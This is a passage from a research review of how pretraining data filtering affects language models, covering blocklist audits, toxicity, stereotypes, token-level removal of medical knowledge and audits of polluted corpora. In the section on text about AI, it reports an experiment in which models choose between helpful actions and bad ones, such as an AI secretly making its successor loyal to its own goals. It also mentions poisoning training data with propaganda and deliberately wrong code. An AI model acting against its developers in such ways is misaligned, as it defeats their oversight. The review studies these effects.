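| Shutterstock word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Hatebase word list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
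| HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions more often. It also flagged more mentions of women than of men, 61.4% against 47.3%.

The team calculated these percentages only among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the list doesn't necessarily remove three-quarters of all sentences about transgender people. It may not even remove such sentences more often than others.

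Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each group and the list flags 50 in each. If other filters flag another 15 sentences about transgender people and 53 about cisgender people, the list accounts for 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. These invented counts almost reproduce the published figures, even though the list flags 5% of the sentences about each group. To show whether the list flags one group more often, the team would need to report flag rates among all sentences about each group.

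Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters had flagged. For example, Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine a wart, which one of the students wanted to keep as health information.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for filters in general, because the team deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and these are likely to be harder cases than usual. The two students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.46, where 1 is perfect). A larger and more varied group might judge the sentences differently.

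### The case for filtering

Despite these errors, word lists need almost no computing power and remove a lot of text that few developers would want a model to imitate. Dodge and colleagues' sample contained about 31,000 pages in largely sexual clusters. Even in their small check of pages mentioning "gay" or "lesbian", most of the pages were offensive or sexual.

Deas and colleagues' annotators also found fewer inappropriate and stereotyping texts in C4 than in the version without the blocklist. They still judged 28.9% of the texts that passed the blocklist inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5% stereotyping. These figures are only a rough guide because the annotators agreed little with one another on either question.

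Restoring all the removed text would not necessarily represent people better. Annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of African American Language were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in adverts. Lucy and colleagues add that removal isn't always harmful, because some authors would rather their work weren't used for training.

Developers can also leave offensive text in the corpus and correct the model's behaviour after pretraining. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 reports on language models and found a shift towards measures taken after pretraining, although many recent reports disclose too little to show what filtering took place. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers should address human concerns at every stage, not only after pretraining.

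The audits are stronger evidence against crude filters than against filtering itself. Dodge and colleagues recommend abandoning word blocklists, and FLUX, a newer pipeline, has done so. A less drastic change would be to remove a page only if it contains several listed words, or if those words make up a minimum share of its text. That would keep a long court judgment that quotes one slur and would probably still remove most pornography.

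None of these audits compares models trained with and without the removed text, so they don't show whether removing it changes what a model learns. A model can still learn about same-sex marriage from other pages, but it may have few other examples of a rare slang word.

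## How filtering changes models' knowledge, bias and behaviour

To find out whether filtering changes a model, researchers train models on differently filtered text and test what they know, which stereotypes they favour and how often they write something toxic. Most of these tests use base models, which have finished pretraining and continue whatever text they are given. Before release, a company usually post-trains a base model using example conversations and judgements about which answers are better. Post-training may shrink, erase or reverse a difference between base models, so only tests on post-trained models can show which differences reach users of the finished assistant.

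### Knowledge by subject

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that range from web pages to court filings. They used C4 without its word blocklist, which they tested separately. To filter for quality, they used the classifier Google had used for its PaLM model, with Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites as the reference set. To filter for toxicity, they dropped pages that Perspective API scored above a threshold.

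They then trained each model to answer questions and tested it on nearly 30 question sets. The table shows the percentage change in score compared with a model trained on all of C4.

| Source or subject of the questions | Mild quality filter (91% of text kept) | Strict quality filter (46% kept) | Strict toxicity filter (61% kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | +6.4 | +0.8 | −0.3 |
| Biomedical | +6.1 | +1.7 | −2.5 |
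| Common sense | +4.7 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Wikipedia | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.8 |
| Web | +0.7 | +0.8 | −4.4 |
| Books | −2.2 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| Average, including a set of altered questions | +2.5 | +0.7 | −2.7 |

The mild quality filter helped most with academic and biomedical questions and harmed answers about books, even though the classifier gives academic and medical writing low scores and books high ones. A classifier's score for a type of text is therefore a poor predictor of how well the model will answer questions in that area.

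Some of these differences are uncertain. The academic and biomedical groups share several question sets, including both parts of ARC, so their gains partly reflect the same questions. The books group contains only one question set. Each model was also trained only once.

The toxicity filter lowered scores in every group. Having less text can't easily explain this, because dropping the least toxic 8% of pages raised the average by 1.7%, while dropping the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7%. In both C4 and the Pile, pages with high toxicity scores tended to be longer and score higher for quality. Some are probably fiction, since the Pile's books contained more profanity and sexual content than its other sources.

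A model can also learn about a subject when filtering removes the most obvious source. When Longpre and colleagues removed the academic papers from the Pile, scores on academic questions rose by 2.2%. When they removed the Common Crawl pages, about twice as much text, those scores fell by 5.9%. General web pages evidently contain a lot of academic knowledge.

The groups in the table don't separate rare facts from common ones. Filtering loses rare facts more easily, but it may also leave the model more room for the facts that remain. Mohri and colleagues cite a synthetic-data experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) in which junk text significantly reduced how much knowledge a model could store.

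In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report that a 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.11 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about little-known people, places and works. A matching model trained without most text about AI scored 0.10. Both models did poorly, and the filter targeted one subject, so the result is only weak evidence of how ordinary quality filters affect a model's knowledge of rare facts.

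### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues also measured how often their base models produced toxic text, by sampling 25 continuations per prompt and scoring them with Perspective API. To test how well the models recognised toxic text, they trained them further on three human-labelled collections of hateful and offensive text, then tested them on new examples. The changes are again relative to a model trained on all of C4.

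| Filter | Text kept | Writing toxic text | Recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove pages with a toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Remove pages with a toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| C4's word blocklist | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Remove the least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Strict quality filter | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% |

Filtering out toxic text made models write much less of it but also made them slightly worse at recognising it. The loss was largest on examples that people had written to fool a classifier. On one such set, the strictest filter lowered the score from 84.2 to 75.6. The blocklist did about as well as the classifier with a threshold of 0.7, but it removed about 50% more text.

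The quality filter made models write more toxic text. This fits the audits in which quality filters kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than others. But that higher rate can't fully explain the increase, because removing the highest-quality pages also raised toxic writing, by 9.7%.

The drop in toxic writing may look larger than it is, because Perspective API was used both to select the training text and to score the output. A model could learn to avoid what this tool flags and still be offensive in other ways. The recognition scores come from models that were trained further to label comments, so the difference in those scores survived some later training. But that training is very different from turning a model into an assistant.

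### Toxic text that made later correction easier

Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers use pretraining to help models recognise toxic text, then curb toxic writing afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a reputation for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised 4chan's share of the mix in steps from zero to 25%. They trained two models on each mix, with 20 to 26 billion tokens per model.

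Their reasoning concerns how models represent concepts. A model can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. If it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. The team measures this overlap as entanglement:

*entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| for any other concept j*

Each *v* is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same line). If the directions for toxicity and medicine overlapped strongly, pushing a model away from toxicity would also disturb what it writes about medicine.

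In tiny models with four dimensions and 12 patterns to learn, a rare pattern became less entangled when it made up more of the training text. The team didn't measure entanglement in the larger models, but found that simple classifiers could detect toxic text from the models' internal activity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when 4chan made up 25% of the training mix. This indirectly supports the explanation.

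The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models trained on a mix that contained 10% 4chan data. The scores, from 0 to 100, are Perspective API's toxicity ratings for the models' output on two sets of prompts. Steering shifts part of the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text. DPO is a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers.

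| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 alone | ToxiGen, with 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 alone | RealToxicityPrompts, with 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it. After every kind of correction it was less toxic, by only about two points with training on example conversations and by much more with DPO. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the benefit mostly levelled off or shrank.

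Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison has to consider both toxicity and prediction. With medium steering, the C4 model scored 28.3 and 20.4 on the two toxicity tests, and its loss rose to 2.72. With weak steering, the model trained with 4chan scored 16.3 and 20.1, with a loss of 2.65. The model trained with 4chan was therefore less toxic on one test, about equal on the other, and better at predicting text.

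This evidence comes from post-trained models, but they were very small and trained on little text. The models trained with 4chan data also had more training text in total. The experiment added concentrated abuse to a filtered corpus, which is different from leaving a toxicity filter out of a normal pipeline. Developers who release a base model for others to adapt have another reason for caution, because some users may skip the correction.

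### Stereotypes in 25 data recipes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of training text affects models' stereotypes. It used 25 one-billion-parameter models from DataDecide, all trained on 100 billion tokens but with different corpora and filters.

CrowS-Pairs, their main benchmark, has 1,677 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second says the same of young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence, after adjusting for length, so 50 means no overall preference. StereoSet works similarly. The first corpus in the table combines RefinedWeb with other Common Crawl text.

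| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb and other Common Crawl text | 56.05 | 61.68 |
| The same, top 10% by a DCLM-style classifier | 59.75 | 63.68 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 | 61.92 |
| The same, top 10% by a DCLM-style classifier | 57.30 | 62.92 |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00 | 59.97 |

The DCLM-style filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on the other. It raised the StereoSet score on both corpora. DCLM-Baseline had already passed through such a classifier, so the second filter selected from pages the first had kept.

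Chance could explain much of this. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten models of 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, and their CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The rise of 3.70 would then be a little over two standard deviations, and the fall of 1.85 would be about one. Across all 25 recipes the standard deviation was 1.77, so seeds alone could account for nearly half of the variance.

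The FineWeb-Edu classifier had a larger effect. Keeping only the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that it scored highest lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, about four standard deviations, and keeping the top 10% lowered it by 3.75. StereoSet scores changed by less than two points in both cases. Perhaps the CrowS-Pairs score fell because educational pages contain fewer casual generalisations about groups of people, but nobody has checked this.

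Scores for single groups are much less reliable. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, and their score varied by 19 points between seeds. A developer who chose a filter because it seemed to reduce one kind of stereotype could easily be misled by random variation between seeds.

### How word patterns may lead to stereotypes

Yahia and colleagues suggest that a model picks up stereotypes from words that often appear near each other. They measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

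*PMI(u, v) = log₂(P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)))*

P(u, v) is the probability that the two words appear within 40 words of each other, and the other two terms are the probabilities of each word alone. One test item describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people. Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as chance predicts, and "diligent" exactly as often as chance predicts. The PMI values are then 1 and 0, and the difference of 1 means the corpus leans towards the stereotype.

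The team calculated this difference for each item in samples of the text used to train two open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The models tended to show a stronger preference for the stereotype on items with a larger difference, even after the team controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation appeared within the first few thousand training steps, while the models were still learning basic language.

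A filter could therefore change a stereotype by changing which words appear together. Removing pages at random, even many of them, would leave PMI about the same. But the team didn't measure PMI in the filtered DataDecide corpora, so this is only a possible explanation for the differences between them.

It is also uncertain whether these differences would remain in a finished assistant. In three other model families, post-training changed the strength of stereotyped preferences only modestly. For professions, the preference grew 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but fell 9% in Llama 3.2. Internal activity copied from a base model into its post-trained version restored the preference about as well as the post-trained model's own activity did.

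This makes it plausible that a filter's effect on stereotypes would persist, but the three families don't include matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The tests also measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability to. An assistant may assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence but refuse to endorse it when a user asks.

### Filtering single tokens to remove a subject

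A developer may also want a model to lack some knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless substitute for such knowledge. They tried to make models bad at medicine without making them worse at related subjects such as biology.

Most filters keep or drop whole documents. If the lentil soup page included a sentence about treating anaemia, a document filter would have to lose the recipe or keep the medical advice. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead:

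1. **Label some examples.** They used features that another team had extracted from the internal activity of Google's Gemma 2 model. If a token strongly activated at least two medical features, they labelled it medical. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical activity, so that it covered phrases as well as single words.
2. **Train a small classifier.** It learned from 8.2 million tokens and used the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.
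3. **Filter the corpus.** In one version, the model could read medical tokens but received no training in predicting them. In the other, the researchers also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to match the loss on medical text of a model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered text. It needed about 1/30 of the computing power to match a model trained with whole documents filtered out.

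The large models trained on filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams but did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. Token filtering did slightly reduce performance in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but in a test with 521-million-parameter models, it reduced biology performance less than document filtering that weakened medicine by the same amount.

The effect was also hard to reverse. The researchers trained the models further on medical text until they caught up with the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens after placeholder filtering as after RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from pretrained models.

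Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model without medical knowledge might be harder to control on medical questions. To test this, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models for chat, then taught them to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the placeholder model refused twice as often as the unfiltered one, and it did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model from document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

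Rathi and Radford argue that the two findings are compatible. A model trained without medicine can refuse correctly if it recognises that medical words are unfamiliar. Toxic text is mostly ordinary words in hostile combinations, so unfamiliarity is a much weaker clue. Models trained on filtered text could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well as the unfiltered model but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation. Such a model could probably refuse all medical questions but not follow a different rule for each specialty.

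The experiment shows that a filter's effect can last through simple chat training. It doesn't show that the method would work for dangerous knowledge in a much larger model. Medicine also has a more distinctive vocabulary than many other subjects.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to behave badly as an AI assistant from stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, mostly from DCLM, then on another 50 billion tokens that included longer documents and practice questions. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and about hostile non-human minds. The list flagged 9.3% of the main training data, which they replaced with repeats of other pages.

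The researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations to other models' training data. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens. In one set, the AI acted as its developers and users would want, and in the other, it acted against them. The test had 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

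| Training text | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, so existing text about AI does seem to affect the base model. Adding good examples worked much better, and combining them with the filter worked about as well as using them alone. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article questions, which could have made those questions too easy, but the improvement was almost as large on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

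After identical post-training, the model trained on good examples still made far fewer bad choices than either the filtered or the unfiltered model. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up making fewer bad choices than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, seeing more bad behaviour early on may have made that behaviour easier to correct.

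These results come from two-choice questions, with one training run per condition. The questions measure which answer a model selects, not what it would do in a long task with real tools. The post-training data mostly addressed misuse and toxic requests, and post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

On seven general benchmarks, the unfiltered model averaged 0.49, the filtered one 0.48 and the one given good examples throughout training 0.45. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training gave an average of 0.47 and kept most of the benefit after post-training, with 15.2% bad choices compared with 13.2% when the examples were used throughout. A developer can add good examples late to an existing base model, whereas filtering text about AI from the main corpus means training a new one.

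## What audits still find in cleaned corpora

A page can pass every step of a cleaning pipeline and still be useless or false. The steps test a page's form, language and resemblance to other text, but none checks its claims against the facts. A fluent page with the false claim that the human heart has three chambers passes as easily as an accurate one.

Resemblance to good text is an imprecise test even of quality. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) found that changing only a document's style would reverse the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision on about 7% of the documents they evaluated.

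The filters also don't check who published a page, except through blocklists of web addresses. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, state media supply 17.8% of FineWeb2's Uyghur pages and 7.8% of its Belarusian ones, but only 0.2% of its Chinese ones. Well over half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state-media pages come from outlets whose editorial line a government controls, while nearly all the Hausa ones come from independent public broadcasters.

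Developers who want to filter by origin have to add a separate step. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) used domain blocklists and a topic filter to remove Russian state propaganda. The paper argues that Russian web text is one-sided on some subjects because Russian law suppresses other views. A topic filter could also remove the few dissenting pages.

### A content farm in Slovak FineWeb2

The Slovak part of FineWeb2 holds 26.5 million documents, too many for people to read. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, to look for defects that the pipeline had missed.

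1. **Explore.** The model worked as an agent, choosing its own next steps with a set of search and counting tools. It could count documents by website, date or other stored properties as often as it liked, but could read at most 300. Its instructions named no type of defect and no neighbouring language.
2. **Write a test.** For each suspected defect, the agent wrote a database query that selects the affected documents, and measured how many there were.
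3. **Check the test.** A native speaker labelled samples of the selected documents, mixed with random ones, without knowing why each was there. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly in Slovak or was unusable as Slovak text. The team accepted a test if at least half of its labelled documents were defective.

Three runs produced seven different tests, and the labels supported six of them.

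| What the test selects | Share of all documents | Defective documents among those labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Content farm | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
| Adult spam, widest test | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| Adult spam, outside Slovak and Czech domains | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Adult spam, strictest test | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak text | 0.17% | 17 of 21 |
| The same, without the content farm's sites | 0.12% | 9 of 17 |
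| Machine-translated articles | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents, for comparison | | 2 of 25 |

The content farm consists of 1,408,437 machine-generated documents on Google's free Firebase hosting service. They combine scraped fragments about money, news and unrelated questions. Because they are more than twice as long as the average document, they supply 12.3% of the corpus's words. The farm was almost absent before 2022, made up 38.7% of a snapshot from early 2023, and had shrunk to 0.39% of the last snapshot in 2024.

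The farm looks unusually clean by the pipeline's own measures. Its average language score is 0.98, far above the Slovak threshold of 0.667, and its pages have almost no near-copies. Šuppa and colleagues tested stricter settings, with a higher language threshold, a tight limit on near-copies, and a requirement that three other language identifiers agree the text was Slovak. These settings kept 86.6% of the farm's documents but only 52.0% of the rest of the corpus, so they would have raised the farm's share from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

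Much of the Czech text comes from online shops that use the same product descriptions in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Language identifiers often confuse Czech and Slovak, and FineWeb2 doesn't apply its wordlist filter to Slovak. The agent's test required three identifiers to agree on Czech, but nearly half of the labelled documents were still acceptable, excluding the content farm's sites. Informal Slovak typed without accents is known to cause such false alarms.

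The unsupported test selected health and lifestyle articles that appear to be machine translations from Russian, published across hundreds of unrelated domains. The native speaker accepted 13 of 14. The agent may still have been right about their origin, because the labelling guidelines allowed decent translations and the native speaker could not see the web addresses. Careful readers and filters may both be unable to tell where a fluent page came from.

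### Simple sampling against the agent

The team also gave the same model 300 documents chosen by a fixed rule, without tools, and asked it to propose tests.

| Documents | Tests supported | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 2 | $1.22 |
| 300 with the lowest language scores | 4 | $1.03 |
| 300 on which language identifiers disagree | 2 | $1.16 |
| 300 with the most near-copies | 2 | $1.06 |
| Agent's choice, first run (197 read) | 2 | $2.21 |
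| Agent's choice, second run (180 read) | 3 | $2.84 |
| Agent's choice, third run (173 read) | 3 | $2.45 |

The sample with the lowest language scores led to more supported tests than any agent run, at less than half the cost. The lead is slim and appeared only after the team restored seven labels missing from the results. Still, the agent was clearly not needed to discover the content farm, since a random sample of 300 documents contains about 16 of the farm's pages.

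The agent also counted how many documents each test selected in the whole corpus, estimated how often each test would be wrong, and worked out why the pipeline had missed those documents. Some of this advantage comes from the set-up, because the model had no tools for counting when it worked from a fixed sample.

Both approaches produce tests that developers can reuse. All seven of the agent's tests run over the full corpus in 0.7 seconds because they need only information stored during earlier processing. Having the model classify every document would cost at least $12,000 each time.

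Such tests catch known defects. The content farm test selects documents from two Firebase domains, so it would miss the same kind of page on another host. One person did the labeling, which measured how often selected documents were bad but not how many bad documents the tests missed.

Machine-generated sites are also a problem in related languages. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues inspected the 250 largest sites in several of their South Slavic corpora after automatic cleaning. Sites with mostly machine-generated or machine-translated text, or with badly garbled characters, held 15% of the texts in the 2024 crawl, compared with 1% in the 2021 and 2022 crawls.

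The supply of machine-written text is still growing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' estimated error rates. They estimate that 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 33% for pages only in English, 17% for pages with no English, and about 6% for pages on .edu and .gov sites. These figures describe the raw crawl, so the share in cleaned corpora may be quite different. They also include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited, which may be good text.

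### Spam phrases in Chinese corpora

Adult and gambling spam is a particular problem in Chinese web text. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) reports spam-like Chinese phrases in the vocabularies of GPT-4o and other OpenAI models. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, gives frequent sequences their own tokens, so these phrases suggest that the text used to build the vocabulary contained a lot of spam. Outsiders can't check this because the training data is secret.

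Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, used the same property of tokenizers to audit corpora whose text is available:

1. **Take a small sample.** In a trial, a sample of 0.25% gave nearly the same mix of categories as the full text.
2. **Train a tokenizer on it.** The tokenizer repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pieces of text, so stock phrases become single tokens. This can reveal new spam terms that a fixed word list would miss.
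3. **Classify the tokens.** A language model uses web search results to sort tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution: adult content, gambling, gaming, online video and odd fragments. It agreed with experts on 97% of test tokens.
4. **Add up the frequencies.** The percentages cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters.

The table shows the Chinese text in 11 open corpora.

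| Corpus | All pollution | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 83.38% | 76.10% | 0.56% |
| mC4 | 25.41% | 0.31% | 23.17% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 4.95% | 1.95% | 1.61% |
| CulturaX | 3.36% | 0.15% | 2.45% |
| ChineseWebText | 2.35% | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| ROOTS | 2.02% | 0.23% | 0.00% |
| WanJuan, MAP-CC, SkyPile, CCI3 and WuDao | 0.50–0.75% | 0.04–0.16% | 0.00–0.15% |

Cleaning seems to make a large difference. CulturaX combines text from mC4 and OSCAR, which its developers intended as raw material, but cleans it further and has far less pollution than either. A subset of ChineseWebText with high quality scores has 0.50% pollution, compared with 2.35% in the full corpus. The remaining spam differs a lot between corpora, and 96% of the polluted tokens appear in only one of the 11. A blocklist made from one corpus would therefore work better on some corpora than on others. A list of mC4's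 polluted tokens would include 69% of those in CulturaX, but a list of CulturaX's would include only 14% of those in mC4.

Zhang and colleagues also audited Common Crawl's own extracted text, using the February crawl from each year.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pollution | 35% | 62% | 63% | 35% | 38% | 80% |
| Adult content | 25% | 55% | 56% | 28% | 31% | 69% |
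| Gambling | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

These percentages are shares of long tokens, not of pages. The count leaves out most everyday Chinese words, which have one or two characters, but includes the long stock phrases that spam pages repeat. If 10 of 100 pages are spam with 100 long tokens each, and the other 90 pages have 10 each, spam makes up 10% of the pages but 53% of the long tokens (1,000 of 1,900). The earlier paper on OpenAI's vocabularies estimated that 2–3% of the Chinese content in corpora such as mC4 was polluted, far below the 25% in the token audit.

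The categories are also broad enough to count "watch online" and the name of a popular game, Honor of Kings, as pollution. The audit uses only one crawl per year, so some of the swings may reflect which sites Common Crawl happened to visit. It is better evidence of differences between corpora than of how much of the Chinese web is spam.

### What the remaining text does to models

Some false text is deliberate. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberately wrong code survived a public code-cleaning pipeline about as often as real code (93.6% against 95.0%). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that reader comments can survive extraction and filtering.

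False text in training data can change a model's answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. In one setting, the models chose the false answer to direct questions at least 95.8% of the time. The effect was much smaller on decisions in a game that drew on the same facts, where false choices rose by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on matching truthful documents. Later training on correct text corrected the models' factual answers but not their decisions, so a factual quiz may miss the remaining damage.

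Slanted text can change preferences too. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor, and the models came to favour that company. Then training them on example conversations removed much of the effect. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of it and one with 709 million kept less than 15%, but much larger models may behave differently. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* also cites an experiment by Waight and colleagues (2026), in which further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to the Chinese government.

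Two studies of junk text reached different results, but the results are compatible because only the first study used junk in place of better text. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) reports that further pretraining on junk posts from Twitter/X made four models worse at reasoning, handling long texts and safety than the same amount of training on control posts. Mohri and colleagues added junk to a sample while keeping all its good text, and found that large enough models could tolerate a lot of random or shuffled text.

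Šuppa and colleagues did not train any models, so nobody has shown how the Slovak content farm affects one. If a developer samples the Slovak corpus evenly, about one word in eight comes from the farm, which at least wastes training. The harm may be greater for a model trained mainly on Slovak than for one that can learn the same facts from English.

The long-term effect of AI-generated text is also uncertain. Visokay and colleagues expect future models to write less like people and more like earlier models, but they did not test this. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier research on model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on the output of other models. Adding such text indiscriminately may cause collapse, while selecting it carefully may prevent collapse or even improve the model.
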